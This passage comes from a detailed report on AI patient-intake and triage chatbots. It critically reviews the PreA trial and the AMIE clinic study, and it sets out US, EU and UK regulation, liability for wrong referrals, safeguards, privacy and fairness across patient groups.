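The group that had an assistant's help, whose consultations averaged 3.17 minutes, did about as well as the group that used PreA alone. A hospital could apparently offer the tool without paying for someone to explain it. But participants had to be able to communicate by mobile phone, or have a carer who could, so the trial can't show how people without either would manage.

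### How much time PreA saved

PreA shortened the average consultation by 76 seconds, or about 29% of a visit that normally lasts less than four and a half minutes. Patients were randomly assigned, so the difference is unlikely to come from one group having easier problems.

The researchers timed each consultation from when the patient and doctor began to talk, after the doctor had read the report. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a PreA report and 4 seconds reading an ordinary one. With reading time included, the doctor saved about 65 seconds per patient, or 24%.

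Patients spent more time overall. Those who used PreA alone chatted with it for about three and a half minutes and saved a little over one minute with the doctor, so the two conversations together took 6.7 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for seeing the doctor without PreA. This may not have bothered people who were sitting in a waiting room anyway, but it would matter more to someone who typed slowly or had to do the same interview at home after work.

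The time saving may also be smaller elsewhere. Tao and colleagues caution that it may depend on crowded hospitals with standardized routines and few resources. A doctor with a 20-minute appointment might use the extra minute to examine the patient or explain a treatment, which could be a better use of the time but wouldn't shorten the visit.

The trial also found, less convincingly, that doctors using PreA saw more patients. Specialists who took part saw an average of 28.5 patients per shift, 15% more than the 24.8 seen by similar specialists who did not. Tao and colleagues suggest that the true effect could be larger, because at most two-thirds of a participating doctor's patients could have used PreA, but they add that doctors can adjust their own pace.

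The trial's own numbers make a smaller effect more likely. The 111 specialists saw an average of about 19 trial patients each, and about 12 of those had used PreA. Saving 65 seconds on each of the 12 would free about 13 minutes. If a specialist saw all 12 in one shift, those 13 minutes would be enough for three or four more patients, roughly the increase the researchers found. But recruitment lasted almost 12 weeks, and a specialist who saw the 12 over several shifts would have gained only a few minutes in each, so something else probably explains much of the difference. The doctors were not randomly chosen, and those who volunteered may have worked faster to begin with.

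Patients' waiting times were about the same for both sets of doctors, at 33.5 and 34.7 minutes. For this comparison, Tao and colleagues had matched the doctors on the number of patients they saw per shift, so the two sets were about equally busy. The similar waits are therefore not good evidence for the team's interpretation that participating doctors saw more patients without making anyone wait longer, and they give no reason to expect that PreA shortens the wait.

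### What the ratings compare

The trial's most dramatic figure is a 113% increase in "care coordination", which was the specialist's rating of how helpful the report was. In the control group, the report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary of the patient's problem would have scored higher. A one-page paper form that patients filled in while they waited might have achieved much of the gain, but the trial had no group that used one.

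The comparison was still realistic for these two hospitals, where doctors routinely received the age-and-sex report, and it shows that PreA was better than what they had. A clinic that already receives a nurse's notes or a proper referral letter should expect a smaller benefit. Some of the time saved might also have been possible with a form, if it helped patients organize their story.

Patients knew whether they had used PreA. Specialists did not know which PreA users had received help, but they could easily tell a full report from one that gave only age and sex. People who have just tried something new and had attention from researchers may rate everything that follows more highly. Patients' scores for communication, attentiveness, personal regard and satisfaction all rose by 0.5 to 0.6 points. A generally better mood could explain this as easily as four separate improvements.

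Tao and colleagues defend the results by noting that both measured times and subjective ratings favored PreA, and that consultations in the control group were about as long as usual at such hospitals. Recorded times are harder to influence than a satisfaction score, but a specialist who had just read a full report could still decide to move faster. Even so, it is striking that patients did not feel hurried by shorter consultations. If specialists had saved time by cutting off patients' explanations, ratings of attentiveness should have fallen.

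Although attentiveness improved overall, high earners and people visiting pediatric departments reported no significant difference. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 specialists called PreA useful or very useful for making decisions, and 60 thought it reduced their workload.

### What the trial can say about quality and safety

Safety was not one of the trial's endpoints, and the researchers did not compare how many serious illnesses doctors missed in each group or how patients fared afterwards. A shorter consultation could be safer if the report drew attention to a symptom the patient would have forgotten to mention, or less safe if the doctor trusted the report and asked fewer questions.

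The doctors' notes provide some indirect evidence. Tao and colleagues trained a program to distinguish notes on 576 patients who had used PreA from notes on 300 who had not, and it did no better than chance. They also found no significant difference in how many diagnoses, tests and treatments the doctors recorded. That is mildly reassuring, because a chatbot that suggests tests could easily lead doctors to order more of them.

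The researchers conclude that doctors were not simply adopting PreA's suggestions. But they had designed the trial to make copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone instead of in the hospital's record system. A hospital that sent the report straight into the record, as most vendors do, would not have this protection. The result is also hard to reconcile with the specialists' opinion of PreA. If it helped most of them make decisions, some sign of that might have appeared in the notes. Either the help made little difference to their decisions, or the notes were too brief to show it.

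Many of the doctors' notes were brief. PreA's possible diagnoses agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of cases, and its suggested tests agreed in 70.7%. For each part of the report, the two disagreed in fewer than 6% of cases, and in the rest the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. Where a comparison was possible, agreement was above 90%. However, the doctors had read PreA's report before writing their notes, so the two opinions were not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy.

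Reviewers who did not know who had written what also rated PreA's reports much higher for quality than the doctors' notes (4.49 against 2.49 for diagnosis). However, the comparison included the blank notes and left out the cases in which PreA and the doctor disagreed, and both choices favor PreA. The result shows that PreA documents a visit more fully than a specialist with four minutes per patient, but a doctor who writes little may still have reasoned well.

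### Training on local conversations made the model worse

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues compared two versions of PreA. They had written the first version's instructions with help from patients, carers, community health workers, nurses and doctors. For the second, they trained the same model further on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics. Both versions then interviewed 300 simulated patients.

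The extra training made the model worse because it learned to imitate rushed consultations. Reviewers' average score for diagnosis fell from 4.67 to 2.47 out of 5. The retrained version gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and suggested no tests in 39% when it should have. It also skipped questions that guidelines recommend and picked up an unfriendly tone.

Other developers have built tools from local conversations. Tao and colleagues give the example of *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (Wan and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial with 2,164 participants in which an LLM worked alongside nurses at a hospital reception. The PreA experiment doesn't show that all such training fails, because it used simulated patients and its reviewers had helped to refine PreA. But a hospital that plans to train an intake tool on its own recorded consultations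 should first check whether they are worth imitating.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE study was much smaller and had no comparison group, but a doctor supervised every conversation and the researchers followed each patient's records for eight weeks. Of the 114 people who started, 100 finished their conversation with AMIE. Two of the 100 did not attend the appointment that followed, which left 98 for the analysis.

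During each chat, a physician watched the patient's screen over a video call. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern that someone would be harmed, if the AI caused serious distress, if its advice could be clinically harmful, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 chats met any of these conditions, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3%.

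The physicians did have to step in less formally. The journal version of the study appeared in the *Lancet* in October 2026. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one conversation and the supervising doctors added clinical information in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says doctors corrected or added to "as many as six" conversations. That is about 6%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%.

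An earlier version of the paper, released in March, reported only three such remarks. In one, the physician asked more about a patient's symptoms and ruled out an emergency. In another, the physician explained which changes should make the patient seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming.

The first two remarks concerned urgency, which an intake tool must judge without help. They arose even though clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. Because of that screening, the study couldn't test whether AMIE recognizes emergencies. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded pregnant patients and those whose main problem was their mental health.

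The absence of safety stops therefore reflects the combined performance of the clinic's staff, AMIE and a watching doctor. The man with indigestion would never have used AMIE if staff had recognized a possible heart attack, and if they had missed it, a doctor would have been watching when he mentioned his arm. A patient using a commercial tool at home may have neither protection. The *Lancet* paper warns that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", Hits Radio reports.

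Two of the 114 people who began a chat had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason in their record. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. A tool that relied on the reason given at booking would have started both interviews on the wrong subject.

One conversation caused a different kind of harm by making the patient anxious. AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis, and a doctor later rated the conversation "somewhat harmful". Triage includes warning people about serious possibilities, so no tool can entirely avoid causing anxiety. But patients in this study could wait up to five days after getting AMIE's list before seeing someone who could examine them.

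### How good AMIE's diagnoses were

AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses per case, and the list included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases and came first in 55.

Three doctors who had not seen AMIE's list worked out each patient's final diagnosis from their records, including later test results and specialists' notes. Two of them then checked whether AMIE's list included that diagnosis or a very close one. These final diagnoses are a better standard than most vignette studies have, because they draw on what doctors learned over the following weeks.

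The study has an important weakness because AMIE could have influenced the diagnoses it was judged against. The doctors who treated the patients had received AMIE's list before the appointment. The risk is greatest in the 52 cases where no test confirmed the diagnosis. AMIE was slightly less accurate in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, but its accuracy was still high, so influence on the doctors can't explain most of its success.

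A list that contains the right diagnosis can still come with the wrong advice about urgency, as Verily's test showed.

Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors. Eight physicians rated both without knowing which were AMIE's. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

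The comparison was unfair to both sides. The doctors had examined the patients and could read their medical records, along with AMIE's transcript and summary, while AMIE had only the chat. But the researchers shortened each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length, which removed more from AMIE's longer lists and may have hidden a tendency to suggest too many diagnoses. The raters could also sometimes tell who had written a plan. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance.

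The researchers didn't show AMIE's treatment plans to patients or doctors, so nobody acted on them. The finding that the plans were about as safe as the doctors' therefore comes from judging the written plans, as in a vignette study, rather than from using them to treat patients.

### What patients and doctors thought of AMIE

Doctors returned 60 surveys about the 98 visits. In 16 of the surveys, the doctor reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. AMIE ran separately from the clinic's record system, so staff had to email the documents, and some doctors disliked having to review the same patient twice. A tool built into the patient's record might avoid both problems.

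In 33 of the other 44 surveys (75%), doctors found AMIE helpful for preparing. Those 33 visits are only a third of all the visits in the study, and nobody knows how the doctors who did not reply would have answered. In 57% of the 44 surveys, the doctor thought AMIE had probably or definitely changed what they did during the visit, but the study can't show whether the change was for the better.

In interviews, ten doctors compared AMIE's summaries to those of a third-year medical student. They said they could spend less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking the story and discussing what to do. Google announced the *Lancet* paper under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The interviews support that possibility, but the study can't confirm what the doctors said because it had no group of patients who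 saw the same doctors without AMIE, and it did not time the visits.

Patients had a more positive attitude to AI after talking to AMIE, and still did after seeing their doctor. They thought it was polite and listened well, but fewer than half were confident it would keep their information private or felt it was honest and trustworthy. Most of the others were neutral.

Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four qualities that both groups scored, including empathy and understanding of the patient's concerns. Companies often have doctors grade their chatbot's manner, and this result suggests that doctors grade too generously.

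The participants were also not quite typical of the clinic's patients. They had to speak English, be registered with the clinic's online portal and have a laptop or desktop computer. At least half of them were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits during the study. A complete history is most useful for older patients, but they also find it hardest to be interviewed by chat. The supervisors noticed that these patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

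Google's parent company paid for the study. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe the approach would be without close supervision by doctors. She called for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care and measure whether patients do better.

### Other tools that work under a doctor

K Health, which supplies several of the hospital tools described earlier, has also compared its software with doctors, using virtual urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system. Brodeur and colleagues describe this as a retrospective evaluation, meaning that it used visits that had already taken place. They take it as a sign that the software's diagnoses and treatment plans could be useful at intake.

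The recommendations in that evaluation came from a group of machine-learning models with added rules, not from an LLM, so the result may not apply to newer products such as PatientGPT, in which an LLM holds the conversation. The evaluation also compared only recommendations, so it doesn't show whether patients' health was any better.

Brodeur and colleagues also mention Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, whose use with patients was feasible and generally safe. A physician has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. That is far stricter than the checks at Hartford HealthCare, where clinicians planned to read about 20 conversations a day. Mo's record is therefore good evidence for using a chatbot when a doctor promptly reviews every reply, but much weaker evidence for using one when most conversations go unread.

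The PreA and AMIE studies measured different things, and neither covers the two decisions that define triage and routing:

| | PreA trial | AMIE study |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Not tested | Not tested, because staff had already excluded emergencies |
| Choice of specialist | Not tested, because patients were already waiting to see one | Not tested, because patients already had a primary care appointment |
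| Whether patients followed advice on where to go | Not tested | Not tested, though 98 of 100 kept the appointment they already had |
| Time | Consultations were 76 seconds shorter; waits were about the same | Not measured |
| Satisfaction | Higher than without PreA, but patients knew which group they were in | Mostly favorable, with no comparison group |
| Health outcome | Not measured | Researchers followed records for eight weeks to establish the diagnosis, but did not test whether AMIE improved anyone's health |

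## What rules and safeguards apply, and who is responsible for a wrong referral?

A physician watched each AMIE chat because the researchers required it. In ordinary use, the operator's procedures and the law determine who checks an intake tool. The law is strictest for tools that count as medical devices.

### When US law treats a tool as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that helps health professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that sets out the agency's current view without being legally binding, lists four conditions that exempt software must meet:

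- It does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms or test results.
- It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

An intake tool that advises patients fails the third condition, and the FDA treats software as a device if it makes recommendations to patients or caregivers. The exemption depends on a trained person judging the software's suggestion, and the man with indigestion has nobody to do that when he reads the advice at home.

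One product can contain both exempt software and a device. The part of an intake tool that tells the man what to do is a device, but the part that summarizes his answers for a doctor may be exempt. The exemption is narrower for urgent conditions, because the FDA reasons that professionals with little time are more likely to over-rely on a computer's suggestion (automation bias). For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements on software that helps a professional decide whether to refer a patient with chronic back pain to a spine surgeon. It does intend to regulate similar software for back pain after an injury, which may need immediate treatment. Software that warned a doctor of the man's "possible heart attack" in its summary might therefore count as a device too.

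A tool can be a medical device even if the FDA has never reviewed it, because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software. The FDA's list of such software includes programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional, as many older symptom checkers do. The list doesn't make clear whether this non-enforcement policy also covers a tool that interviews patients freely, chooses between an ambulance and an appointment, and makes the booking. According to the FDA's *Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply?*, the policy generally applies to patient software that doesn't suggest specific treatments, so a tool that also recommended an antacid would have a weaker case for being covered. A hospital should ask the company whether the FDA has cleared its tool and,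 if not, which policy the company relies on.

The January guidance kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental shift toward deregulation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, had presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

Whether device law applies also depends on what the company intends the software to do. OpenAI describes Health in ChatGPT as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, whereas a hospital's intake tool is meant to direct patients to care. The two could have the same conversation with the man but differ in legal status. A disclaimer isn't conclusive, because the FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product.

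The rules may change. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess, test and monitor devices that use generative AI. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. In its discussion paper, the FDA considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A tool that tells patients to stay at home, with no clinician checking the advice, would rank high on both independence and seriousness of error.

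### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment decisions. It places software that informs such decisions in at least Class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause death or serious deterioration. Manufacturers can certify most Class I devices themselves, but an independent assessor called a notified body must approve devices in Class IIa and above. A company would struggle to justify Class I for a tool that decides whether someone needs an ambulance.

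The AI Act adds requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including rules on data quality, robustness and human oversight. This group includes medical devices that need a notified body (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*). The act also lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (European Union, *AI Act Documents*). Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), that list also covers emergency triage systems that don't qualify as high-risk through device law, so a company couldn't avoid high-risk status by certifying an emergency triage tool as Class I.

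It is less clear which tools count as emergency triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives two examples: software that prioritizes patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that triggers emergency services in a medical institution, as long as neither performs clinical assessment or diagnosis. Software that only schedules appointments is not on the high-risk list. An intake tool that evaluates a patient's symptoms at home performs a clinical assessment, so it is more likely to be high-risk as a medical device. The examples don't cover a tool that only chooses a hospital department, like the one at Xinhua Hospital.

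The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements:

| Type of tool | High-risk requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Medical device that needs a notified body | August 2, 2028 |
| Any other emergency triage system | December 2, 2027 |
| Software that only schedules appointments | Not on the high-risk list |

Device law applies in the meantime. A tool on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Replacing a tool's language model could plausibly count as a significant change, but the amendment doesn't define the term.

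Legislators considered a proposal to move medical devices but kept them under both the AI Act and medical device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit where device law already provides equal protection.

The AI Act does not apply to tools offered only in Great Britain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software there as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Britain kept older classification rules that put much of this software in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products. Stricter rules took effect in June 2025 for monitoring devices that are in use and reporting serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

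### Posing as a clinician and disclosing AI

Several US states also regulate how an AI tool presents itself. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bans AI tools and their advertising from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the advice. It applies to companies that develop or deploy such tools. Licensing boards can seek a court order, and each use of a banned term is a separate violation. A Medical Board of California (2025) paper on the bill quotes a warning that convincing imitations of health professionals are especially dangerous for children and people with low health or digital literacy.

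A tool that signed its messages "Dr." would probably break this law. The bill does not mention "consultation", so a company might be able to keep using that word if it made clear that software was giving the advice.

An earlier law, the California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024), requires healthcare providers to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human. It exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. It also doesn't cover messages about scheduling or billing, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). If a clinic's tool advised the man to see a doctor next week, it would have to include the label unless a licensed professional had reviewed the advice first. He would know from the label that he was talking to software,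 but not whether the advice was safe.

Since January 1, 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when AI is used in their diagnosis or treatment, with limited exceptions for emergencies, according to AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. Other states focus on mental health. Tennessee prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Maine bars licensed mental health professionals from using AI that interacts with patients independently, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so a therapy practice there might be unable to let a tool interview new patients on its own.

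### Who may be liable for under-triage

These disclosure laws don't determine who pays if a tool tells the man to wait and he has a heart attack at home. No US state had passed an AI liability bill by spring 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), so courts would probably apply ordinary negligence and product liability law. In a negligence claim, he or his family would have to show that somebody failed in a duty of care and that earlier treatment would probably have prevented some of the harm. The likeliest defendant depends on what went wrong:

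| What happened | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The tool never asked about pain elsewhere | The developer |
| The tool raised an alert, but the hospital had assigned nobody to answer it | The health system |
| A nurse read that his arm ached and he felt clammy, and still approved a routine appointment | The nurse and the nurse's employer |
| The tool asked about other pain, and he said he had none | Possibly nobody |

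Several parties could share responsibility for a wrong referral. The health system, for example, might be partly at fault if it bought the tool without testing it.

Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strong when the flaw is in the model or its instructions, which a hospital often can't inspect. It is weaker for problems developers don't control, such as a shortage of nurses to answer alerts.

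Developers may try to blame clinicians for wrong referrals. A California bill in Manatt Health's tracker would stop developers and operators from arguing that they are no longer liable because a clinician failed to override the AI. The clinician may never have seen the conversation, since hospitals such as Hartford have staff read only a small sample.

Companies may also rely on disclaimers. One Illinois bill would stop chatbot operators from disclaiming liability when wrong information injures a user, unless they correct the information and cure the harm within 30 days of being notified. That exception would rarely help an operator after a missed heart attack, because dead heart muscle can't be restored. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and allow claims against both developers and deployers. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to apply a new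 directive that expressly includes software in product liability.

Under the AI Act, a hospital that turns a general AI system into a high-risk intake tool can become the tool's legal provider, which may give it more responsibility than it expects. The company that made the original system must then share documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing, unless it had clearly specified that the system should not be made into a high-risk one. In that case, the hospital could have legal duties without the information it needs to meet them.

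Any claim over a wrong referral will depend on good records. Rerunning a conversation may not reproduce an LLM's error, so the operator should keep the transcript, the advice as the patient saw it, and the model version and instructions in use at the time. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, an insurer, advises physicians to document AI's role in clinical decisions, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*.

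### What each safeguard can catch

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed red-flag rules | Dangerous combinations of symptoms that the tool has recorded | Symptoms that the patient didn't mention or the LLM misread |
| Clinician review before advice | Poor judgement and obvious gaps in the interview | Facts the patient left out, and errors the reviewer accepts too readily |
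| Clinician review after advice | Recurring errors, and individual ones if staff can call the patient back in time | Most individual errors, if staff read only a sample |
| Follow-up of patients sent home | Missed illness, even if the transcript looked fine | Patients who don't respond or who deteriorate before the call |
| Incident reports | Serious harm that somebody connects to the tool | Harm that nobody recognizes or reports |
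| Retesting after an update | New errors on known cases | Errors on kinds of cases that the test doesn't include |

Red-flag rules are the cheapest of these safeguards, and they work immediately, which matters in a heart attack. Having a clinician review each conversation before the patient gets advice is safer in principle but takes many staff hours. At two minutes per review, a hospital with 2,000 conversations a day would need about 67 hours of clinicians' time daily, or more than eight people working full shifts. It could save time by reviewing only patients the tool was about to send home or book for a routine visit, because under-triage is most dangerous in those groups. Advice to call an ambulance should not wait for a reviewer.

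Follow-up is the only safeguard in the table that systematically checks what happened to patients. A hospital could phone a random sample of patients the next day, which would also identify those who had gone to another hospital. The sample has to be large, because even if staff reached 3,000 patients and none had needed emergency care, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000.

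Incident reports help find individual failures but can't show how common they are. Many of the Swedish reports had too little detail for Ilicki and colleagues to use. Reporting may also depend on a tool's legal status. If the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for a tool, it may not enforce the duty to report serious injuries either.

A test after a model update should repeat each case, because a single run can miss an error. If an updated tool under-triaged an emergency in one run out of five, it would pass a single test of that case 80% of the time, but would pass ten in a row only about 11% of the time. The test should also include full conversations, since a new model might judge written cases better but ask worse questions. A hospital's contract should require the company to announce model changes before they reach patients.

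### Privacy

Doctronic's free chat is anonymous, which protects someone with an embarrassing symptom, but the company can't call to follow up with a user who never gave a name or phone number. A tool could let users choose whether to give their contact details and explain that anonymous users won't get a follow-up call.

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, clinics, insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use independently of these organizations. The symptoms the man types into his hospital's portal could therefore have different legal protection from the same symptoms typed into a general chatbot.

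Chatbot operators also face a surge of lawsuits under wiretap laws, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. States such as California and Pennsylvania generally require everyone in a conversation to consent to its recording, so these claims can depend on whether the user agreed before the chat began. The lawsuits involve chatbots in general, but intake tools collect more sensitive information than most. The Texas insurer also advises physicians to make sure that AI tools don't use patients' health information to train other AI tools.

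### Language, age and literacy

There is little evidence on whether intake tools work equally well for everyone, partly because the AMIE and PreA studies excluded people who might find the tools hard to use. Age probably affects how much of a patient's history a tool collects. AMIE's older patients often took longer and had more to describe, so a tool that stopped after a fixed time or number of questions would collect a smaller share of their history. People with low health literacy may also give incomplete histories, since even the Oxford participants, who had all the facts in writing, often left out important ones. It is unclear from Bean and colleagues' figures how much of that was due to literacy.

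The tests described earlier used several languages, but with different models and cases, so their scores can't show whether a tool does worse in one language than another. Developers could check by running the same cases in each language, including versions in simpler or less fluent wording. A red-flag rule for "sweating" may fail if the LLM fails to detect the symptom when a patient describes it in another language or dialect.

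Confirming with real patients that a tool is equally safe across language groups would take a very large study. If a tool under-triaged 5% of emergencies among English speakers and 10% among Spanish speakers, a study would need about 430 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of users had an emergency, that would mean more than 21,000 users per group. A small hospital couldn't reach that number quickly, so hospitals using the same tool would have to pool their results.

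The FDA recommends that exempt software for professionals come with information about the groups it was tested on and any for which its accuracy is unknown or varies widely. That recommendation doesn't cover advice given directly to patients, who are less able than doctors to notice when a tool performs badly for people like them. In the EU, the amended AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data isn't sufficient. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.
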